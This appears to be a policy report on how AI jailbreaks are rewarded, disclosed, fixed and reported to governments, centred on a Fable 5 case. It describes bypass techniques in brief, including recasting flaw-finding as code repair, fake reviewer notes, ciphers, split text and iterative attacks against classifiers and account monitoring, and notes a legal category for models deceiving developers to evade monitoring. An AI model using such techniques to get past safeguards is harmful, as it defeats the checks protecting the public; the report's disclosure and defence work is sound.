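Paying for jailbreaks is also difficult, because it's hard to tell when two are the same. Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Engineers can usually find and compare the faulty code behind two software reports, but two prompts may work for the same reason without anyone being able to show it. A bounty that paid for each of FAR.AI's 448 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 would have paid for the same weaknesses many times.

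### What else a finder can do with a jailbreak

A jailbreak usually earns less than a serious software flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional software flaw. That is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

Some companies pay for jailbreaks of other companies' models. 0DIN offers $500 to $1,000 for a way past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for a way to extract its weights (*Program Scope*). Gray Swan relaunched its jailbreaking contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading developers' models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

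Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 pays nothing. An unpaid programme may be enough for researchers who want credit or a safer model, but it does little to attract those who might otherwise sell what they find.

### Are good-faith testers protected?

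The developer could sue a tester or close the tester's account. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do research in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against such researchers if they avoid harming users, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw and don't demand money for their silence. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith.

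The safe harbour covers research done under a policy whose scope excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. A jailbreaker could argue that Anthropic invites jailbreak reports in the same document, so it should protect the people who send them. Anthropic could answer that inviting reports does not authorise the testing. Anthropic could easily remove this doubt by naming jailbreak research in the safe harbour.

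Even a clear promise not to sue wouldn't stop the developer from suspending an account. Anthropic's safe harbour doesn't mention suspension, and OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that repeatedly trigger its safeguards. Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and those attempts look like an attack to a monitoring system. Anthropic gives participants in its biology bounty separate access for authorised testing, but an ordinary customer could lose an account that their business depends on.

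In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, adding to the one it has offered for conventional software since 2022. It sets out how organisations should authorise and protect people who test AI systems in good faith, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It helps only researchers who test the systems of companies that adopt it.

Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't cover systems that a service provider owns or operates, and it tells researchers to follow that provider's rules. A researcher who attacks Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock may therefore need permission from AWS as well.

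### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers settled on a way to report software flaws after a long struggle with software companies. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the company confirms and repairs it. Both keep quiet for a limited time, typically a few months, and then the finder publishes the details. The deadline gives the company a reason to repair the flaw promptly, and users learn from the published details that they need to install the update.

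Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes a recent case in which researchers from the security company Hacktron AI, with help from Claude, exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum. They obtained login tokens that also worked for ChatGPT and for the site where OpenAI keeps its code. They submitted a proposed change to a private code repository to prove that they had access, but did not explore sensitive information. They reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty, and OpenAI then fixed them.

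When a flaw affects products from many companies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, can act as a go-between, as it has since 1988. It takes the report, works with the affected companies on repairs, arranges the period of secrecy and publishes an advisory afterwards, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

### How far does this carry over to jailbreaks?

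Private reporting suits jailbreaks as well as software flaws, because the developer needs time to respond in both cases. Publishing a jailbreak is harder to justify than publishing a software flaw. Software users need to know about a flaw to install the fix, but the developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards for all users without their help. Other developers may still need to know about the jailbreak, and customers may want to judge how well a company protects its models. These are good reasons to publish that a jailbreak existed and how severe it was, but weaker reasons to publish how it worked.

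It may also be impossible to describe a jailbreak in general terms without giving it away. A researcher can usually say which program has a flaw and what kind it is without releasing the attack code, which would still take a reader skill and time to write. Amazon's technique, by contrast, was essentially to ask Fable 5 to repair code instead of asking it to find flaws, so anyone who reads a one-sentence description can try it.

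It is also harder to decide when the secrecy period should end. A software company can usually name the version that fixes a flaw. A developer that trains a classifier to block 99% of attempts has made the jailbreak much less useful but hasn't removed it. A complete fix might never come, so a rule for publication would need either a deadline or an agreed level of protection.

Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models are the hardest to report under the current rules. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks finders to send a separate report to each affected company. To learn which companies are affected, the finder has to try the jailbreak on each company's model, which may breach that company's usage policy. NDAs can also restrict whom testers may tell. A participant in both biology bounties might find a technique that works on Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic forbids participants to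 disclose jailbreaks outside its programme without consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts and findings, so the participant could need permission from each company before telling the other.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could solve this if the first developer to receive the report passed it on. But the agreement doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, and a member might hesitate to share a working attack on its own product with competitors.

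### Secrecy and the case for reform

Developers have a good reason to want some secrecy, because attackers can immediately use a working jailbreak that is published before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Anthropic's NDA also covers the test questions, details of the classifiers and the identities of other participants. The questions and classifier details could help an attacker or let a later participant prepare for the test, so keeping them confidential is reasonable even after a fix.

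Critics object to how much the NDAs cover and how long they last. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Outsiders then can't learn how many reports of serious jailbreaks a developer has received or how quickly it fixed the problems, which are the facts most likely to embarrass the company. Moussouris, the disclosure expert who read Amazon's report, asks why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially with no guarantee of payment.

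Requiring secrecy can also backfire, because some researchers refuse to sign confidentiality agreements and publish their jailbreaks on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to complaints on Hacker News that participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. These comments don't show how many capable testers stay away, but the complaint follows from the rules, under which the developer grades the work, decides the payment and controls whether anyone else may see it.

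Gleave's experience suggests that even testers with better connections to developers run into problems. FAR.AI, which he leads, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains any particular failure to reply, which could also result from having too few staff to answer reports.

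They ask each developer to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the rubric for judging severity, and let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Keep reporting channels open all year and for all serious kinds of harm.
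- Share jailbreaks and data for training safeguards with other developers regularly, much as companies share data on crashes of self-driving cars.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating framework, published three months after the essay, partly achieves the second change for cyber jailbreaks, but it doesn't create an appeal process. The first change works for complicated attacks, which a researcher can describe without making them easy to copy, but not for a technique as simple as Amazon's.

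In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, where a finder would need to submit only once. It would check who submitters are, grade their reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay bounties from a fund that developers finance. After the secrecy period, it would help finders publish and would release statistics on how long each developer took to fix problems.

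A clearinghouse would address several problems that a single developer can't solve, particularly conflicting NDAs and developers grading their own flaws. But it would also hold unfixed jailbreaks for the world's strongest models, making it an attractive target for spies and criminals, and it would depend on the companies it graded for money and cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both do this kind of testing, so they would benefit from better channels but also know the current ones well.

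In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's vulnerability disclosure process, but developers don't have to respond to these reports.

### What contracts require of cloud hosts and partners

It is not publicly known whether contracts require Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the Glasswing partners to tell Anthropic about a jailbreak, or how quickly. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Amazon had to notify Anthropic in June, or whether any contract restricted what its chief executive could tell officials.

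The standard terms for cloud customers are public. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* both provide for monitoring, but neither requires a customer who comes across a jailbreak to report it. The addendum lets Google store customers' prompts and answers for up to 60 days, longer than the 30 days Google gives elsewhere for these models, and have staff review them for violations. Companies that resell the service must impose equivalent terms on their own customers. The *Service Specific Terms* let Anthropic keep and review customers' traffic on models such as Fable 5.

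The same is true of the published conditions for security professionals who use Claude with looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes identity checks, account protection rules and limits on the number of users. Companies that want to use this access in services for their own customers must also accept a separate Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, but Anthropic doesn't say there whether the addendum includes a duty to report. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a verified user who deliberately tests the remaining safeguards risks losing access.

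Monitoring can miss a successful jailbreak, so it is a poor substitute for a report. On Google's cloud, verified users must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use. Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged traffic that the programme normally requires, so Anthropic currently admits only organisations with an exemption from data retention there. If one of those organisations finds a jailbreak on Bedrock, Anthropic may not learn of it unless the organisation chooses to report it.

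## How is a reported jailbreak fixed, and how is the fix checked?

When a developer receives a jailbreak report, it has to find out whether the jailbreak works and then change the safeguards without blocking too many harmless requests. A full repair has seven steps:

1. Reproduce the report by sending the same prompts to the same version of the model, with the same filters on, and counting how often they work.
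2. Judge how severe the jailbreak is, and so how much disruption a repair is worth.
3. Apply a stopgap, such as blocking a whole topic or withdrawing the model.
4. Retrain a classifier, or the model itself, on examples of the technique.
5. Test the new safeguards on harmless requests to see how many more they block.
6. Ask the finder or another outside tester to attack again.
7. Deploy the repair on every cloud that serves the model.

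Stopgaps are quick because they use controls the developer already has. The developer can lower a classifier's threshold or switch off a model without any training, but either step also affects customers who did nothing wrong. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

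Retraining a classifier takes longer, since the developer has to prepare examples and test the result. But a classifier only decides what to block, and the developer can replace it without changing the main model. Retraining the main model is slower still because it changes the weights behind every answer. The developer has to check again that the model writes good code, gives sound medical information and refuses other dangerous requests, then send the new weights to each cloud. The developer may also have to retrain the probes that read the model's internal activations.

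Anthropic expects a few jailbreaks to exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long time to patch. For example, if a jailbreak relied on the model's knowledge of rare languages, the developer could not remove that knowledge without harming the people who speak those languages.

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that no developer can offer a model nobody can jailbreak, so what matters is how severe a breach is and how fast the developer responds. The speed of Anthropic's response was also part of the dispute over Fable 5. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official complained that the way the company addressed vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

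### Repairs from the 2025 government tests

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI tested systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. The fastest documented repair from that work took one business day. It fixed two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

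OpenAI does not describe the fix. Engineers can often fix a software flaw by changing a small piece of code, so one day is a poor guide to how long a jailbreak takes to fix.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards is a better guide to how a fix is made and checked. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI gave the testers its internal rules on biological misuse, the written reasoning of its AI monitors, and versions of the model without certain guardrails. It also turned off individual protections so the testers could attack the others separately. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

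UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers. Some reports described weaknesses in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier does little to fix such a weakness if the content never reaches the classifier.

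Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its constitutional classifiers, along with models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could also read internal documents on known weaknesses and see the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic describes five kinds of finding and its response to each.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False notes in the text, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed it, could get past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
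| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text escaped notice when split into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

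In the second and most ambitious repair, Anthropic restructured the safeguards. If it had blocked only that one encoding, attackers might have switched to another. The restructuring presumably took much longer than patching the false notes, though Anthropic does not give times for any of the five repairs.

The institutes have published little about whether the repairs worked. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice from CAISI's parent agency, says the work led to concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and adds that access to non-public tools and safeguard details helped the evaluations. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger, but this is OpenAI's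 summary of UK AISI's opinion.

### The classifier that followed the Amazon report

In the Amazon case, the government's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 completely, and this served as the stopgap. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, also mentions an earlier stopgap that sent certain risky prompts to a weaker model. This may only be the ordinary fallback to Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had from its release.

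Working closely with the government, Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It announced the result on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic does not say how many attempts it tested or how much it varied their wording. By the rule of three, about 300 independent attempts with no successes would be enough to claim a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence. Anthropic would have needed more if any had succeeded. The company also gives no figure for the extra false positives, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests the fix blocks for each risky one it stops.

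There is little published evidence that anyone outside Anthropic checked the repair. CAISI's verdict that the old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong" is known only through Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the phrase to CAISI, but it comes from Anthropic's post. The 2025 notice about CAISI's work predates Fable 5 by nine months, so it can't confirm the repair.

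Even if CAISI holds exactly that view, it applies to both the old and new safeguards. It therefore supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was well protected all along, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier helped or confirm the 99% figure. Amazon helped review the evidence, but Anthropic does not say that Amazon's researchers attacked the repaired model.

The closest thing to a government statement came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He gave no test results in the post. In a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw, he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (iTnews, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*). Making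 the approval conditional seems sensible, since the repair blocks most attempts but not all of them.

The repair inconvenienced programmers by causing extra fallbacks to Opus 4.8. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes these fallbacks as temporary, while Anthropic refined the safeguards over the following weeks.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction comes from the decision to let customers search source code for flaws, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers became. Fable 5.1 still blocks customers from developing exploits, so the one piece of demonstration code in Amazon's report is still forbidden.

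### What a 99% block rate means under retries

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

The figure changes a great deal under other assumptions that also fit a block rate of about 99% or higher. In the last column of the next table, the classifier always blocks 90% of harmful tasks, however often the attacker tries, and lets the other 10% through on one attempt in ten, so the average success rate for a single attempt is again 1%. All the rates are illustrative.

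| Attempts at one task | Independent, 1% chance each | Independent, 0.1% chance each | Only some tasks can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 10% |

The last column best describes an attacker who keeps repeating the same words. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than any of the columns suggest. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a UK AISI method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that refines an attack using only the system's external responses, so an attacker using it would not need to see the classifier's scores.

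Account monitoring limits both kinds of persistence. If a developer closed an account after ten blocked attempts, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 10% chance per account and would need ten or eleven accounts on average. Each new account takes time and money, and may leave payment details or other evidence that links it to the last one.

Towards the end of the 2025 tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, UK AISI's testers triggered many moderation flags while developing each universal attack. They could continue because OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing.

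Monitoring is part of Anthropic's stated plan for Fable 5. In its June statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company says it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to shut down successful attacks quickly. But Amazon's technique would be hard to spot in an account's history, because 100 requests to repair code may come from an attacker or an ordinary programmer.

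Anthropic also argues that the attempts that get through are of little use, because the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The original technique also seems to have had limited value. Fortune (2026) points out that the jailbreak, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help.

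If Anthropic is right, an attacker with a 63% chance of one success could have obtained the same result from a weaker model. The same 1% failure rate would be much more worrying for a universal jailbreak that produced working attacks. But Anthropic's argument depends on its judgement of what the technique can do, and the published tests used only simple flaws. Nobody outside the company has published a sample of the answers that still get through.

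### Does a repair close one technique or a whole class?

If a developer blocks only the exact prompts in a report, an attacker can easily get around the fix. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested whether a developer could do better after seeing only a few examples. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class, instead of relying on safeguards that withstand every attack from the start.

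The researchers tested six known kinds of attack on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the main test, they gave the defence one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind, keeping the style of the attack but changing the harmful subject. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless requests, to retrain a classifier that screened users' prompts.

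They tested the resulting classifier on new attacks of the same kinds, and then on altered versions it had not seen. The success rate fell by 99.6% for the first group and 93.6% for the second. If an attack had worked 500 times in 1,000 before the repair, these reductions would leave 2 and 32 successes. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full set.

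One of the simpler defences, which looked for telltale patterns in the text, also cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did. A fix can therefore do very well in a test that repeats the reported technique and still fail when an attacker adapts it. Anthropic's 99% figure refers to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", so it is comparable to the easier test, which used attacks of the same kind. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions.

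The study's finding of few false positives may not carry over to cybersecurity either. Its harmful requests were openly harmful, and its harmless ones were ordinary chatbot queries already filtered for inappropriate content. Amazon's technique used a request that programmers make every day. If a developer generated 1,000 imitations of it, many would look exactly like honest requests to repair code, and a classifier trained to block them would block honest programmers too. That probably explains much of the increase in false positives after the June fix.

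Evidence from deployed systems is mixed on whether fixes also stop variations of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 restructuring was an attempt to block a whole class of jailbreaks, while UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had just blocked in GPT-5.6 Sol. The Amazon classifier covers a described behaviour rather than a fixed prompt, so it should be broader than a text filter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 after the repair, but it was looking for something much broader than Amazon's technique, so its result doesn't show whether variations of that technique still work.

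Peng and colleagues also explain that rapid response works only if the developer learns of a jailbreak before attackers have done much damage with it. It suits misuse that requires many exchanges, because the developer may notice and repair the weakness partway through. If a single answer could cause great harm, the repair would come too late. They add that attackers who know how the repair works may design techniques to avoid it.

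By this reasoning, rapid response works better against long cyberattacks than against a biology question with one dangerous answer. That is a reason to make safeguards for biology stricter from the start, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Loosening the biology safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then spent several weeks working out which it could allow. It announced the change on 7 August 2026. The work addressed over-blocking rather than a jailbreak, but it followed many of the same steps, and Anthropic described them more fully than it had for the Amazon repair.

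According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution (the plain-language rules behind its training) and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Staff then used the revised rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

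In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model than before. Patients can more easily ask about a blood test, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists and drug developers gain much less.

Anthropic reported that the classifier now blocks 85% fewer requests, but did not publish how many harmful requests it now misses. A developer needs both numbers to judge the change. Anthropic says it made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would be a real improvement. Miss rates from before and after the change would show how far it succeeded.

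The case also shows that retraining a classifier is not always fast. The Amazon repair took less than three weeks and targeted one behaviour. The biology update took several weeks because Anthropic had to redefine what the classifier blocked across an entire subject. Loosening a safeguard may also allow a jailbreak to work again if the old, broader classifier happened to block it. A careful developer would re-run known jailbreaks after each such change.

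### Round-the-clock reports and the return to the clouds

In June, Anthropic promised to create a team to monitor its key channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, so that a serious report sent on a Friday night would not wait until Monday. This is different from monitoring customers' traffic, which can reveal attacks that nobody has reported. Anthropic did not promise to reply to reports or fix jailbreaks within a set time.

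The benefit of round-the-clock cover also depends on where a report arrives. A cloud host's researchers might send a finding to a contact they already have at Anthropic, and that person may be asleep. The cover helps with such reports only if the company treats those contacts as key channels or its staff pass the reports on at once.

Anthropic gave no date for Fable 5's return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In its 1 July update, it reported that access was restored but did not mention the clouds, so it is unclear how long the delay lasted.

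In this case, the delay inconvenienced customers but did not leave them with weaker safeguards, because Fable 5 was offline on the clouds too. A delay would be more dangerous if the model were still running. If the new classifier reached the developer's own service on Monday and one of the clouds on Thursday, an attacker could use the old weakness on that cloud for three more days. To prevent this, the developer would have to update every cloud at nearly the same time, or ask the slower cloud provider to suspend the model until the fix was ready.

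## When are governments and other companies told of a jailbreak?

A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak before anyone has misused it usually has no legal duty to tell a government. The European Union, California and New York require reports of serious incidents, but they define an incident almost entirely by the harm it has caused. The US federal government relies on developers' promises to report jailbreaks, and developers warn one another under a voluntary agreement.

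### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models with a connection to New York |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | Critical safety incidents, nearly all of which involve harm | The same as in California |
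| Deadline | 15 days for the harms listed above; less for graver ones | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Must they report a jailbreak that has caused no harm? | No | No | No |

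In the EU, a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may instead show by other means that they comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

Under the copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the 15 days start when a company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only suspects, with good reason, that the model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes the form the Commission created for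 these reports. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk AI systems, which come under a separate duty, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

Under the code, a "near miss" is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon might count as one if the finder reported it and nobody used it. The reporting deadlines wouldn't apply, but the AI Office might still learn of the jailbreak. Companies that sign the code give the office a report justifying why each model's risks are acceptable, and must keep it up to date. A jailbreak that undermined the justification could force a company to revise the report.

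California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

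Only the deception category can apply without harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a user who tricks the model. Harm from a jailbreak would normally qualify only if a catastrophic risk had become reality. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

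The definition is much narrower for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write an exploit and then directed the attack personally, the developer might not have to report it even if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The definition also covers a model "evading the control" of its developer. That phrase seems intended for a model acting on its own, though a lawyer could argue that it includes a jailbroken model.

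The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. In June, Anthropic played down Amazon's finding by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws. The exception would not apply on that basis, but it might apply to some of the flaws because public catalogues listed them.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies don't have to report even a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but California's Office of Emergency Services only has to review developers' reports. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

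New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but legislators won a 72-hour one. Legislators also required developers to report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred, whereas California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened.

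Suppose a developer has good reason to believe on a Monday that someone used its model to make a poison that killed 60 people, but needs two more weeks to be certain. New York would require a report by Thursday. In California, the developer could argue that its 15-day reporting period had not yet begun.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers that fail to report, or that break their own published safety frameworks, face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer could therefore make a voluntary promise to report serious jailbreaks enforceable by writing it into its framework. The new office may also consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to extend the duty to report to some harmless jailbreaks without passing another law.

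Both states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer doesn't have to announce a harmless jailbreak, but it could break the law by publicly calling a jailbreak trivial when it knew that jailbreak could help someone kill many people. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

### Cloud hosts have no matching duty

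Both state laws require developers to report incidents involving their own frontier models. Amazon would have to report an incident involving a frontier model it had trained, but not one involving Claude Fable 5, which it only hosts. The EU places the duty on the model's provider, normally the company that developed it.

This can delay reports when the host has the evidence. AWS stores the Fable traffic on Bedrock and does not pass the prompts to Anthropic, so AWS staff might be the first to see that a customer had used a jailbreak in an attack. These laws wouldn't require AWS to report this to a government, and Anthropic's deadline wouldn't begin until it learned of the attack. A private contract may require AWS to tell Anthropic promptly, but the terms are not public. Legislators could shorten the delay by requiring hosts to give the developer evidence of a serious incident within a day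 or two.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate organisations' scans for software flaws so they don't conflict, confirm that the flaws are real, and help distribute the most urgent repairs first.

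The order does not mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model found an unknown flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse could help get the software fixed, but it has no stated role in fixing the model's safeguards. The clearinghouse would have had little to do with Amazon's finding, because the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves.

The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for early access to powerful models. The NSA director would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. When Fable 5 came out, the agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish this work.

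Early access might help testers find a jailbreak before the public can use the model, but the tests in the order cover only the model's cybersecurity abilities, not its safeguards. A very capable model could be safe to release behind strong classifiers, and a moderately capable one could have almost no protection.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to require approval for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, also describes a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for the government as mandatory. A developer that has just watched the government shut down a competitor's model may feel unable to refuse a voluntary request.

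The same article argues that if governments intervene in releases at all, they should follow a predictable process so that companies know which standards to meet. It discloses that Andrew, one of the people behind the publication, sits on Amazon's board. In a letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. Such standards would be most useful for disclosure if they specified which jailbreaks a developer must report, to which agency and how soon.

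### Anthropic's promises to the government

When the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic committed to quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse it identifies, assess how serious it is and notify the appropriate officials. It also committed to let the government test the new safeguards it builds in response, to share reports on attackers before publishing them, and to take part in the clearinghouse.

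Anthropic goes further than the executive order in one respect by promising to give designated government partners early access to its safeguards as well as its models, so they can look for jailbreaks before a broad release. This applies only to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. It also offered computing power for government testing and research.

Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks leaves its key terms, "significant" and "quickly", undefined, and the company will investigate and rate a jailbreak before it notifies anyone. It rated Amazon's technique as minor, so it could have kept this promise in June without telling the government about the technique. That would hardly have satisfied officials who saw the finding as a national security threat.

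A shared severity scale could make the promise more precise. For example, Anthropic could commit to notifying CAISI of a finding within 24 hours if either Anthropic or the finder rates it high or critical. A developer then couldn't avoid the duty by rating a finding too low. CAISI would receive some false alarms, but a preliminary notice need not lead to action against the model.

Anthropic wants the government to turn these arrangements into strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. That would also benefit Anthropic, because if only one company reports its jailbreaks, officials may wrongly conclude that its models are the least secure.

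### How developers warn one another

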